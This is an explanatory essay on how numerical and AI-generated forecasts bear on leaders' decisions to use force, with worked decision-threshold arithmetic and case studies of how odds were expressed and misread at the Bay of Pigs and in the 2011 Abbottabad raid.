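# AI forecasts in crises: how they may change leaders' decisions, confidence and blame

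## What does a forecast give a leader, and what is left to decide?

A probabilistic forecast states as a number how likely an event is, as when advisers tell a president that a mission to rescue hostages has a 40 percent chance of success. Presidents have long received estimates of likelihood from generals and intelligence analysts, mostly in words and occasionally in numbers. An AI forecast is a probabilistic forecast made by an AI system, alone or combined with human judgment. These forecasts reopen some old questions about the use of force, such as whether a leader who is given odds becomes more willing to act or more confident than the evidence justifies, and who takes the blame when a mission fails.

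A 40 percent chance of success does not settle whether the president should order the rescue. Those odds would be good enough for an operation with little to lose and much to gain, but far too low for one that might start a war. The president also needs to know how reliable the forecasters are, and whether they would count the rescue as a success if only half the hostages came home.

### When is 40 percent enough?

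Decision theorists answer this with a decision threshold, the probability of success above which acting is worth its risks. Let *p* be the probability that the mission succeeds, B the gain if it does, and C the loss if it fails, counting both against the alternative of staying home. The expected value of going is then

*p*B − (1 − *p*)C.

Going beats staying when this is above zero, which means when *p*B is larger than (1 − *p*)C. Moving everything with *p* in it to one side gives *p*(B + C) > C, and so the rule is to act if

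*p* > C / (B + C).

Suppose the president puts the gain at 60 and the loss at 40. The threshold is then 40/100, or 0.4. At a 30 percent chance of success, the expected value of acting is 18 − 28 = −10, so the president should not act. At 70 percent it is 42 − 12 = +30, so the president should act. At exactly 40 percent it is zero, and the president has no reason to prefer either course.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* to work out how probable a disease must be before a doctor treats it. A later paper, *The threshold model revisited*, gives the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is benefit and H is harm. The units cancel, so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

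The difficulty is in setting that ratio. If a failed raid could widen into a war, the president might put C at 140, which raises the threshold to 0.7. If the hostages are in growing danger, so that waiting means a loss of 20, then success is 80 better than waiting and failure only 20 worse, and the threshold falls to 0.2. A 40 percent forecast therefore clearly favors waiting in the first case and a raid in the second.

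Real decisions are more complicated than this. A larger force may raise both *p* and C, and a raid can partly succeed. A leader may also be able to wait for better intelligence. The value of waiting depends on analytic confidence, which is how firmly an estimate is held, judged by how far new information could shift it.

Some soldiers reject such estimates altogether. The former defense secretary James Mattis wrote that science cannot accurately predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, a study of how foreign policy officials handle uncertainty, replies that nobody can support a policy without believing its chances are good enough for the expected gains to exceed the expected losses. A president who values success at 60 and failure at −40 and orders the raid is acting as though *p* were above 0.4, even if nobody has stated a number. This seems right,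 so the remaining question is how to estimate well. Friedman grants that the estimate is still subjective.

### Sherman Kent's odds table

The rule needs a number, but advisers have usually used estimative language, phrases such as "likely" or "fair chance" that stand in for odds. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for fellow CIA analysts, describes a misunderstanding this caused. In March 1951 the agency issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, whose drafters called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues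 who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

If the threshold for acting is 0.4, a reader who takes the forecast to mean the bottom of that range would do nothing and one who takes it to mean the top would act, and both could cite the same sentence.

Kent and a lawyer colleague, Max Foster, set out to tie words to numbers. Their first attempt matched 11 phrases to 11 sets of odds, and they dropped it because the distinctions were finer than the evidence could bear. The version they kept had five steps:

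| Odds | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 93 percent, give or take about 6 | Almost certain |
| 75 percent, give or take about 12 | Probable |
| 50 percent, give or take about 10 | Chances about even |
| 30 percent, give or take about 10 | Probably not |
| 7 percent, give or take about 5 | Almost certainly not |

They used "possible", without an adjective, only for important things whose odds nobody could estimate. The list does not include "fair chance", the phrase the Joint Chiefs of Staff used for the Bay of Pigs plan in 1961.

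Many colleagues ignored the table, and some laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued back and made some reasonable points. One thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He also suspected a less creditable motive, that writers want phrases that sound definite but leave them free of responsibility.

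Kent conceded another difficulty in a footnote, and it bears directly on the use of force. A 30 percent chance of something grave is highly significant, yet the correct phrase for it in his table is "probably not", which sounds like advice to forget about it. In effect, the wording implies that a leader can ignore any risk below 50 percent, whatever the stakes.

Kent campaigned for 14 years to get a common vocabulary for probability adopted, without success, according to Heard (2019), a review of Friedman's *War and Chance* by a then-serving CIA officer using a pen name. Lists matching words to odds became routine only after Congress created a Director of National Intelligence and common analytic standards followed in 2007. Friedman wants analysts to go further and give single figures, such as 75 percent, instead of ranges. Heard finds his reasoning strong but the book oddly short on politics,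 since rival agencies, old commitments and domestic pressure also shape decisions.

### How to tell whether the number is any good

A clear forecast can still be inaccurate. The basic test is calibration, or how closely the stated odds match results. If a forecaster gives each of 50 missions a 40 percent chance of success and about 20 succeed, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 succeed, the figure should have been 20 percent.

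The threshold rule depends on calibrated odds, according to *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), and is unreliable without them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of success to missions that succeed 30 percent of the time. A president who would gain 60 from a success and lose 40 from a failure goes ahead, expecting to gain 10 per mission on average, but instead loses 10.

The usual overall measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a mission a 40 percent chance of success scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the mission fails and 0.6², or 0.36, if it succeeds. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score also penalizes exaggerated confidence. If a forecaster correctly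 believes the chance is 70 percent, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.25 for a forecast of 90 percent.

Good calibration alone is of little use to a leader. Imagine that 40 percent of all rescue missions succeed. One forecaster says 40 percent every time, is perfectly calibrated, and has a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Another sorts the missions into two equal groups, rates one at 70 percent and the other at 10, is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.15. The president with a threshold of 0.4 learns nothing from the first forecaster. With the second, the president orders the missions rated at 70 percent, turns down the rest, and gains an average of 15 per mission considered.

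*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) splits the Brier score into a loss from poor calibration and a loss from poor sorting. A leader whose threshold is 0.4 needs a forecaster who is reliable around 0.4, but the score covers performance across all possible thresholds, so a forecaster with a good score could still be unreliable there.

All this takes a long record of similar cases, which doctors have but presidents mostly lack. Friedman draws on nearly one million geopolitical forecasts, collected with sponsorship from US intelligence agencies, and finds that people can give informative numerical odds on world politics, which rebuts the claim that such numbers are meaningless. The finding is weaker evidence about the odds for one secret raid, which has no such record behind it.

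### Cheaper forecasts and the value of judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) argues that leaders matter more when AI makes forecasts plentiful. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, including estimates of the future. Judgment specifies what each result would be worth. In the threshold formula, *p* comes from prediction, and B and C come from judgment.

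Their reasoning comes from economics. Just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper, they need more judgment when predictions become easier to get. A president who once got one estimate for one plan could ask an AI system for the odds on 20 versions of the raid, by sea or by air, tonight or next week. Someone would then have to decide B and C for each version. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, describes that as putting a value on life and on a military objective at the same time.

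Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people keep the advantage in strategy and command because the data are sparse and the judgment is hard. Sparse data also make estimates of *p* less reliable, and an opponent who knows that a government relies on these forecasts can feed the system false data or change the situation it was built to predict.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models decisions in which judgment, meaning working out the payoffs, takes time and delay reduces their value. A forecast helps because the decision-maker need not think through situations that will not arise. In this model, better forecasts and better judgment reinforce each other only within limits. If judgment is so slow that the decision-maker gives up on it and takes the safe option, forecasts add nothing. If it is so easy that the decision-maker would have thought through every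 situation anyway, a forecast partly replaces that work. A crisis with only hours to decide could plausibly push a president toward the first of these cases, with excellent forecasts but no considered view of the stakes.

The same economists have since qualified the claim in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). They find that skill at choosing the right action in a given situation does not always become more valuable when people get an AI tool, because the tool also leads them to put in less effort. Their example is a doctor with a diagnostic program. The work is theoretical and does not deal with decisions about war, but the same concern applies to a White House staff that stops checking the forecasts.

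They also note that generative AI supplies some judgment itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 remark that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values therefore looks dated, since anyone can now ask a language model to propose values for B and C. The better reason to leave those values to the president is political. Voters and legislators can hold a president, but not a model, accountable for the value placed on soldiers' lives.

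### When a good decision ends badly

Suppose a forecast gives a rescue a 70 percent chance of success, the president's threshold for acting is 40 percent, and the rescue fails. Friedman raises the same problem with a 30 percent event that happens, and asks how anyone could tell error from bad luck. Nobody can from one case, because a single result can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

A single result is still some evidence. Suppose one adviser gave a mission a 70 percent chance of success, another gave it 30 percent, and a critic thought each equally likely to be right. If the mission fails, the critic should now think the pessimist is 70 percent likely to be right, because failure was more than twice as likely under the pessimist's forecast. Had the advisers said 40 and 30 percent, the same failure would raise that probability only to about 54 percent. By ordinary statistical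 standards, it would take well over a hundred comparable missions to tell the 40 and 30 percent forecasts apart.

The decision is separate from the forecast. With stakes of 60 and 40, a president who orders ten missions that each have a true 70 percent chance of success chooses well every time and should expect three failures. A president who orders one at 30 percent chooses badly but may still look bold, because such a mission succeeds three times in ten. Friedman makes a similar point about real presidents. Barack Obama's 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound ended far better than John F. Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion, but Friedman finds the confusion over probability among Obama's advisers more troubling in many ways.

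People still judge decisions by their results, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. This is partly reasonable, because the result is public, while the odds were probably secret and the president may never have written down B and C. Policymakers' memories don't help either, since, as Heard remarks, they tend to recall their own history to their advantage.

Responsibility and blame therefore need separate names. Responsibility is the duty to answer for a decision, whoever advised it. Blame is the fault that the public, legislators or courts assign after a bad outcome. The president whose 70 percent mission failed is fully responsible for ordering it and may get far more blame than the choice deserved, while the one whose 30 percent mission succeeded is just as responsible and will probably get none. Luck also affects how much blame advisers get. Friedman distinguishes advisers who keep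 their estimates vague because they fear unfair criticism from those who do so to escape criticism they deserve. A single failed raid cannot show whether an estimate was poor or just unlucky, but a long record of scored forecasts would help.

### Forecasting a war and picking a target

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns software that identifies targets. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish this software from AI that informs the decision whether to go to war, and complain that scholars and governments have looked mostly at the battlefield.

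The threshold formula helps to show how targeting differs from forecasting about a war. A targeting program repeatedly helps to answer questions such as whether a truck is a missile launcher. Commanders can fix the acceptable risk in advance, through rules of engagement, and officers then apply it to each new case. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe targeting error as the typical danger where the goals are clear and the data are poor. A forecast about a war addresses a question that comes up once, such as whether a rescue will succeed or whether the other side will retaliate, and the head of government has to work out the stakes afresh. The law differs too, since humanitarian law governs how armies fight and the UN Charter governs whether states may resort to force.

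Erskine and Miller expect human leaders to keep making the final decisions where AI only advises, but fear that they will cede responsibility anyway, partly through automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when one should have rejected it. They acknowledge that their scenario is still speculative. A president may have days to decide and many advisers, while an officer clearing a list of targets may have only seconds for each. But the president may lack what the officer has, a long run of earlier cases that show when the system tends to be wrong.

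## What did "a fair chance" mean at the Bay of Pigs?

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, hoping to overthrow Fidel Castro. They surrendered two days later. President Kennedy had inherited the project from Dwight Eisenhower, and eight days after taking office he told the Defense Department to review it. On 3 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wrote to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

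The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* gives the full text, in which "a fair chance" comes after sixteen other conclusions, several of them worrying. The Chiefs thought the landing should succeed against light opposition. But they called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and expected them to fail against moderate, determined resistance. About 826 ground troops would face an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. The Cuban Army could eventually crush the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or reinforcements arrived. The Chiefs also admitted that their knowledge of the exiles' fighting ability was second- and third-hand.

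It is unclear which event the odds were for. The exiles had to land, hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and join guerrillas in the hills if the army drove them out. In an annex, the staff judged that the force should manage the landing and the retreat to the hills, and gave "a fair chance" only to the middle task, which depended on the Cuban public. In the summary, the Chiefs applied the phrase to "ultimate success", which General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, later agreed meant Castro's overthrow. A reader could easily assume that the confidence about the landing also applied to the overthrow.

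### Three in ten, or a plan that should work?

Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, meant the phrase as a warning, in the sense that a grade of C means fair work. Friedman takes this from the historian Peter Wyden, who interviewed Gray about fifteen years later. Gray told Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten, and he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. He gave that number from memory, knowing that the invasion had failed, and no one has pointed to a 1961 document that contains it.

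McNamara's reading was close to Gray's. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 28 January meeting records his doubt that so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile. On 3 May, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he told investigators that the Chiefs had thought the plan marginal but good enough to try. He put the chance of uprisings at perhaps four or five in ten. Friedman writes that McNamara knew the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work, which is a little stronger than the notes of his testimony.

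General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, took part in the Chiefs' discussions. He read "a fair chance" and concluded that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Since one of the men behind the assessment took it that way, it is hard to blame civilians for doing the same.

The CIA's planners had an operation to defend, and Friedman notes that they cited the "fair chance" judgment in a 17 February paper as support for the invasion. That month Richard Bissell, the CIA deputy director in charge of the operation, wrote that the exile force had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation. The chronology also lists a 30 January briefing at which CIA officers rated the likelihood of success "very high", though only for holding the first objective long enough to bring in a provisional government.

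At a lunch with the investigators on 16 May, Kennedy recalled that the chance of "some success" had seemed "fairly good", according to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1961) by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations. Kennedy reasoned that exiles who could not hold the beachhead could become guerrillas. He had also seen "a good chance" of an uprising. By then he was talking about a different plan, and he meant something much looser by success than the overthrow of Castro.

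### The plan changed and the phrase did not

The plan that the Chiefs rated in February called for a landing near the town of Trinidad, at the foot of the Escambray Mountains. On 11 March Kennedy said he could not endorse anything so "spectacular", because the United States had to be able to deny its part. The State Department wanted a beachhead with an airfield, so that the bombers could appear to be flying from Cuban soil. The CIA drew up three alternatives in about three days. The Chiefs preferred the one on the Zapata peninsula, a swampy area around the Bay of Pigs, but added that none of the three was as good as Trinidad.

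They had spent about an hour on the question, according to testimony in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of an earlier session of the inquiry. They received the final plan on 15 April, two days before the landing.

| | Plan rated on 3 February | Landing of 17 April |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Beaches beside Trinidad | Two beaches in and near the Bay of Pigs |
| Refuge if beaten | Mountains close by | Swamp, with the mountains a long way off |
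| Air strikes before the landing | On the day before, to cripple Castro's air force | Eight bombers two days before |
| Air strikes on the day | Planned | Dawn strike canceled the night before |
| Size of force | About 1,000 | About 1,400 |

McNamara testified that a larger force and better supplies had raised the plan's odds of success, while weaker air support and the new landing site had lowered them. He called the series of changes "a gradual erosion of the plan". Nobody recalculated the odds as the plan changed. When asked in May what the odds had been, General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Joint Staff, said he had felt that Zapata had "less than a fair chance". Lemnitzer said he could put it that way too, but that the Chiefs had really thought it a fair chance "of a lower grade". If "fair" meant 30 percent, both men were putting the odds of the actual landing below that.

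The one explicit number had come in February, when three officers inspected the exiles' camp in Guatemala and reported odds of about 85 to 15 against achieving surprise, because the preparations were so visible. The Joint Chiefs' air specialists warned that without surprise the attack would fail. Together, these judgments implied at most a 15 percent chance of success. If McNamara's estimate of a four or five in ten chance of an uprising applied even after a surprise landing, the chance of overthrowing Castro was 6 to 8 percent. The Chiefs approved the report on 10 March and told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

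The exiles achieved surprise, but the attack on Castro's planes failed. On 15 April the bombers destroyed only five for certain, far fewer than the pilots had reported. At about 9:30 on the night before the landing, the White House called off the dawn strike meant to destroy the rest. The next morning a Cuban fighter sank a freighter carrying ten days of reserve ammunition, and the other ships fled.

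### Public responsibility, private blame

At a press conference on 21 April, Kennedy called himself the responsible officer of the government. Gallup soon measured his approval at 83 percent, the highest of his presidency. The poll cannot show whether Americans were rewarding him for accepting responsibility for the failure or rallying behind a president in a crisis.

In private, Kennedy blamed his advisers. By Friedman's account, he grumbled to an aide that the Chiefs had sat "nodding, saying it would work". At the May lunch he was milder. He thought the Chiefs could have said more forcefully that Zapata would fail without control of the air. He also thought the case for the canceled strike had perhaps been put too weakly, and said canceling it had probably been a mistake.

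Kennedy had asked General Maxwell Taylor to find out what went wrong. The other members of the inquiry were Burke, who was one of the Joint Chiefs; Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA; and the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, so all but Taylor were judging themselves or a close relative. In its secret report, the Taylor committee (1961) spread the blame widely. It concluded that the operation's leaders had not always made their case forcefully and clearly enough, and that the Chiefs had given an impression of approval by going along with Zapata. It also faulted the government for running the affair through improvised meetings, with few written records.

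They disagreed about whether the landing could have succeeded with control of the air, which mattered a great deal for the blame. Taylor and Robert Kennedy were inclined to think that even then the beachhead could not have lasted long unless many Cubans rose up or American forces stepped in. That would make the original plan the main problem. Burke and Dulles dissented in a footnote, arguing that with ammunition and air cover the exiles might have set off a chain reaction across Cuba. That puts more of the blame on the White House's decision to cancel the strike. Each man's view suited the institution or person he was closest to, though they may all have been sincere, and there is no way to test who was right.

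A volume of the CIA's internal history, published by the National Security Archive, raises the possibility that the committee's record was skewed to protect the president, but the evidence is thin. Robert Kennedy wrote that his brother had realized on the first day that there would be difficulty, which fits poorly with the committee's account of a president who knew little about the fighting.

The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, was harsher on his own agency in *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick* (1961), which reviewed everything from staffing to security. According to the National Security Archive (2026), he found that CIA officials misled the White House into believing that success was still likely, when they should have told the president to halt the operation. The next director, John McCone, burned most of the twenty copies. Bissell replied in January 1962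 with *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell*, arguing that the agency had built an effective force, moved it in secret and landed it at night on a hostile shore. Jack Hawkins, the Marine colonel who ran the military side for the CIA, had already written that canceling the air strikes "doomed the operation".

Kennedy considered breaking up the CIA but did not. Dulles left in November 1961 and Bissell in February 1962. Lemnitzer remained chairman until the autumn of 1962, when Taylor replaced him.

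During the inquiry, McNamara wanted every decision in writing, because that "would engender responsibility". He also refused to single out the CIA, calling the failure "a Government debacle" and recalling that everyone in the room had approved the plan. By contrast, another participant, whom the notes do not name, wanted future operations arranged so that the president would not have to assume the responsibility.

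### Was Kennedy misled?

The usual charge that the CIA oversold the invasion's odds of success is half right. Four days before the landing, Hawkins sent an enthusiastic report on the exiles' readiness, which reached the president. On 16 March the planners had estimated that 25 percent of Cubans would actively support a force that secured a foothold (National Archives 1961). Kirkpatrick found no intelligence showing that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders. Dulles later maintained that the CIA had promised the president only a good fighting chance. This broadly fits the surviving language, but the phrase is as vague as the Chiefs' "fair chance". It also hardly clears the CIA, which was writing about a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro as well.

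Kennedy also had warnings. Thomas Mann, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, objected to the plan, and on 18 February the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave the president Mann's view alongside Bissell's. Kennedy said at the May lunch that he had understood the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad and overridden it for political reasons. The Taylor committee was therefore wrong about him when it concluded that this preference apparently never reached senior civilians. It may have been right about McNamara, who thought the Chiefs liked Zapata better, although Lemnitzer said he had told McNamara of the preference twice and put it in writing.

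Several people share responsibility for the canceled strike. President Kennedy canceled it on the advice of Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Bissell and Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, went to Rusk that night to protest. Rusk offered to let them telephone Kennedy, but they saw no point in it. Kennedy later said that he had thought control of the air important but not absolutely essential, and that he would have let the strike go ahead if he had thought it essential.

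The charge is best supported on the guerrilla option. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy was already focused on this fallback in February. Officials repeatedly assured him that a beaten force could carry on as guerrillas, and he said this had greatly influenced him. The assurance was false. The CIA had trained only the first 375 or so recruits in guerrilla warfare and had prepared the brigade as a whole for a conventional battle. To avoid defeatist talk, CIA officers agreed not to discuss the contingency with anyone below battalion commander. The Bay of Pigs was also surrounded by swamp and far from the mountains.

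This looks more like careless briefing than a plot to deceive. Lemnitzer had also believed it and had not ordered his own study. When the investigators told him the possibility had never really existed, he answered, "Then we were badly misinformed."

### Would "30 percent" have stopped the invasion?

There is a good case that hearing "30 percent" instead of "a fair chance" would have made a difference. Kennedy had doubts from the start and was looking for reasons to be careful. He withheld formal approval until about midday on 16 April and kept the right to cancel up to a day before the landing. He could not have remembered "30 percent" as agreement, and Bissell could not have quoted it as an endorsement. A number would also have made later changes to the plan harder to miss. Once Trinidad had been rated at 30 percent, somebody would probably have asked for a figure for Zapata, and for a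 new one after each cut in the air strikes. Because "fair" could describe every version of the plan, nobody had to lower the estimate.

But McNamara's account fits this view poorly, because he already thought the plan was marginal and supported it anyway. He gave three reasons. Bringing the exiles home would suggest that the United States would not help others fight Communism. There might never be another chance to remove Castro without using Americans. And if the landing failed, the men could become guerrillas, so the world would not see a total defeat.

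The planners had good reason to feel hurried. According to CIA intelligence, within six months an exile force would probably be too weak to overthrow Castro. Lemnitzer worried about Cuban pilots training on Soviet MiG fighters in Czechoslovakia. The brigade could not stay in Guatemala, and it would not hold together for long in the United States. Dulles testified that he and his colleagues had told Kennedy very clearly that calling off the operation would be very unpleasant. Kennedy himself said in May that sending the men home might have turned out worse than the invasion.

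Secrecy made it harder for anyone to challenge the estimate. Officials handed out papers at the start of a meeting and collected them at the end, and few people outside the project could check its assumptions. The Chiefs had the 85-to-15 estimate, which was clear and pessimistic, and the planning went on. This is the closest thing to a test of whether a number would have helped, but it is imperfect because the Taylor committee does not say whether Kennedy saw the estimate.

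Whether a 30 percent chance was too low depended on the stakes, which Kennedy misjudged. Suppose success was worth 60 points and a crushing defeat would lose 40. The invasion would then be worth trying only if its chance of success was above 40 percent. If the guerrilla fallback he expected cut the loss to 15, that threshold would fall to 20 percent, and a 30 percent chance would look good enough. He also thought disbanding the brigade would be very harmful, which made going ahead look better still. Hearing "30 percent" alone would probably have led him to ask harder questions and perhaps delay, but not to cancel. He would have found the plan much harder to approve if he had also been told that the survivors would have nowhere to go.

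## What did the numbers do in the decision to raid bin Laden's compound?

Fifty years after the Joint Chiefs gave the Cuban invasion "a fair chance", Barack Obama's advisers gave him percentages for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and he found them confusing. In 2010 the CIA had followed a courier who once worked for bin Laden to the walled compound in Abbottabad, a town with a military academy. In an intercepted phone call, the courier had said he was with the same people as before. A tall man paced the grounds and never left. Nobody had a photograph of bin Laden there, and the man could have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

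### Who gave which figure?

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) reconstruct the debate from journalists' accounts. In spring 2011, Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden lived in the compound.

| Who | Estimate | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden | 95 percent | Closest to the evidence; some colleagues suspected that the search had biased the team leader |
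| Most of the others | About 80 percent | The same circumstantial case |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60 percent | Had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war |
| The most skeptical analysts | 30 or 40 percent | Looked for other explanations of the evidence |

The accounts differ most on the lowest estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute these to a red team, a group assigned to challenge the CIA's case. Mark Bowden, who interviewed Obama for a book on the raid, said in a radio interview carried by BTPM (2012) that some of these skeptics went as low as 20 percent. But in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, CTC Sentinel's interview for the raid's tenth anniversary, Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, remembered the red team's range as 40 to 60 percent. Officials kept almost nothing on paper, so all these figures depend on memory.

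Morell told Bowden that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012) quotes him as saying he would have stayed at 60 percent even if a human source had reported that bin Laden was in the compound. He said the case for Iraqi weapons had been "much stronger". Learning caution from Iraq is reasonable, but staying at 60 percent after such a report is harder to defend, since a direct report from a credible source ought to raise anyone's estimate.

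Obama told the meeting that whether bin Laden was in the compound was "a flip of the coin" and that he could not assume any greater certainty. On 4 May, two days after the raid, he called it "a 55/45 situation" on television (American Presidency Project, *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"*, 2011). In his 2020 memoir, he again put the odds at 50-50, according to *Obama was '50-50' certain about OBL's presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020).

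### Turning a range into one estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have reduced the range to one figure without losing anything he needed for the choice. They compare it to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which urn it is. In one urn 40 percent of the marbles are red, and in the other 80 percent are. Your chance of a red marble is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80, or 60 percent. If you think the 80 percent figure is twice as credible as the 40, your chance becomes ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 40, or about 67 percent.

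The same method works for a room full of advisers. A simple average of four of the figures Obama heard is

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75,

or about 69 percent. With 30 at the bottom instead of 40, it is 66. Either way, the advisers' combined estimate was about two in three, well above Obama's coin flip.

Simple averaging counts each distinct figure once. Most of the advisers were near 80 percent, so an average over people would probably have been higher. Simple averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose one analyst learns that a country is importing arms and puts the chance of war at 30 percent, while another learns of secret air exercises and says 40. Someone who knew both facts should probably go above 40, not choose the average of 35. Morell's remark suggests that differing evidence was not a problem in the Abbottabad debate.

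It is harder to decide how much weight each adviser deserves. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team because its job was to be skeptical. The case for this is weaker if, as *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014) describes, its members gave their honest estimates after looking for other explanations. But the weights would have to be extreme to justify Obama's figure of 50 percent. If he had given the 40 percent estimate as much weight as the other three together, the result would still have been 59 percent. To reach 50, he would have had to give it about three-quarters of the total weight.

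Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two reasons why he went so low. People often answer complicated questions with fifty-fifty, and they also adjust uncertain odds in the cautious direction. That direction depends on the question. A cautious analyst would lower the odds of having found bin Laden but raise the odds of a terrorist attack. Caution belongs in how heavily a leader weighs the harm of failure, because a leader who also lowers the probability of success counts that harm twice.

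### Did the percentages disguise uncertainty?

Obama complained that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. According to Friedman, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later called the percentages "not particularly meaningful" because they were all subjective judgment anyway. The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that when Obama said "50-50", he was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability of 0.5.

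Kay is probably right that Obama was not reporting a careful calculation. Obama said 50-50 at one time and 55-45 at another, and he almost certainly didn't think the difference mattered. But he did need a rough probability. He told CBS that the risks were worth taking for "a good chance" of badly disabling al-Qaeda, and he would presumably have felt differently about a 5 percent chance that bin Laden was home. He also told Bowden that a president is "always dealing with probabilities".

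Clapper was right that the figures were subjective, but this proves less than he thought. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree with him on that point, but say that a number makes a subjective belief clear. In their test, you choose between winning a prize if a prediction comes true and winning it if you draw a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles in 100. If you prefer the prediction, you think its probability is at least 30 percent. You can find your own figure by changing the number of red marbles until you have no preference.

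In WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack, like Sherman Kent's "poets", says he thinks a figure such as 67 percent conveys false precision. Jeffrey Friedman suggests in the same broadcast that the president be told the estimate, how far people disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change. For Abbottabad, he suggested 65 percent, with individual estimates ranging from 40 to 95 percent and little prospect of a better estimate. That is more informative than "50-50" and does not hide the disagreement.

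### When is it worth waiting for better intelligence?

Analysts usually express confidence as low, medium or high, depending on the quality of their sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser think a president who must choose between acting and waiting needs to know instead how far the estimate could move, which they call its responsiveness. They imagine three briefings that Obama could have received in April 2011, each starting from a 70 percent chance that bin Laden was in the compound.

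In one scenario, the CIA has run out of ways to learn more, and in a month the estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 percent. In another, there is a 75 percent chance that the estimate rises to 80, a 20 percent chance that it drops to 50, and a 5 percent chance that analysts rule out that bin Laden is there. In the last, there is a 35 percent chance of proving that he is there, a 15 percent chance of proving that he is not, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. The average of the possible future estimates must be 70 percent in all three, the same as the current estimate, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it.

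Suppose the stakes are again a gain of 60 and a loss of 40, and that a month's delay carries a 10 percent chance of losing bin Laden altogether. Acting now is then worth 30 in every case, but the value of waiting differs:

| What the analysts expect in a month | Act now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes only | 30 | 27 |
| A 5 percent chance of ruling him out | 30 | 28.8 |
| A 15 percent chance of ruling him out | 30 | 32.4 |

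Waiting pays only in the last case, because only there is it likely enough to save the president from raiding the wrong house.

By late April, the situation seems to have been close to the first row. There had been roughly 40 intelligence reviews, and Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told Obama that the agency was probably near the limit of what it could learn soon. McRaven wanted a dark night, and his helicopters performed badly in heat, so he thought that if they missed the first two weeks of May, they might have to wait four months, with a growing risk of leaks. A president may therefore have to rely on a shaky estimate because no better one will arrive in time.

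### Was he there, and would the raid work?

All these percentages were estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, not the chance that the SEALs, the Navy commandos who would carry out the raid, could fly in, find him and get out. Obama treated the two questions separately. Kompas (2011), an Indonesian newspaper, reports that he told the raiders afterward that he had felt "fifty-fifty confidence" that bin Laden was there but "100 per cent confidence" in them. Newsday's *Obama divided counsel on commando raid* confused the two, describing his 55-45 estimate as "barely better-than-even odds of success".

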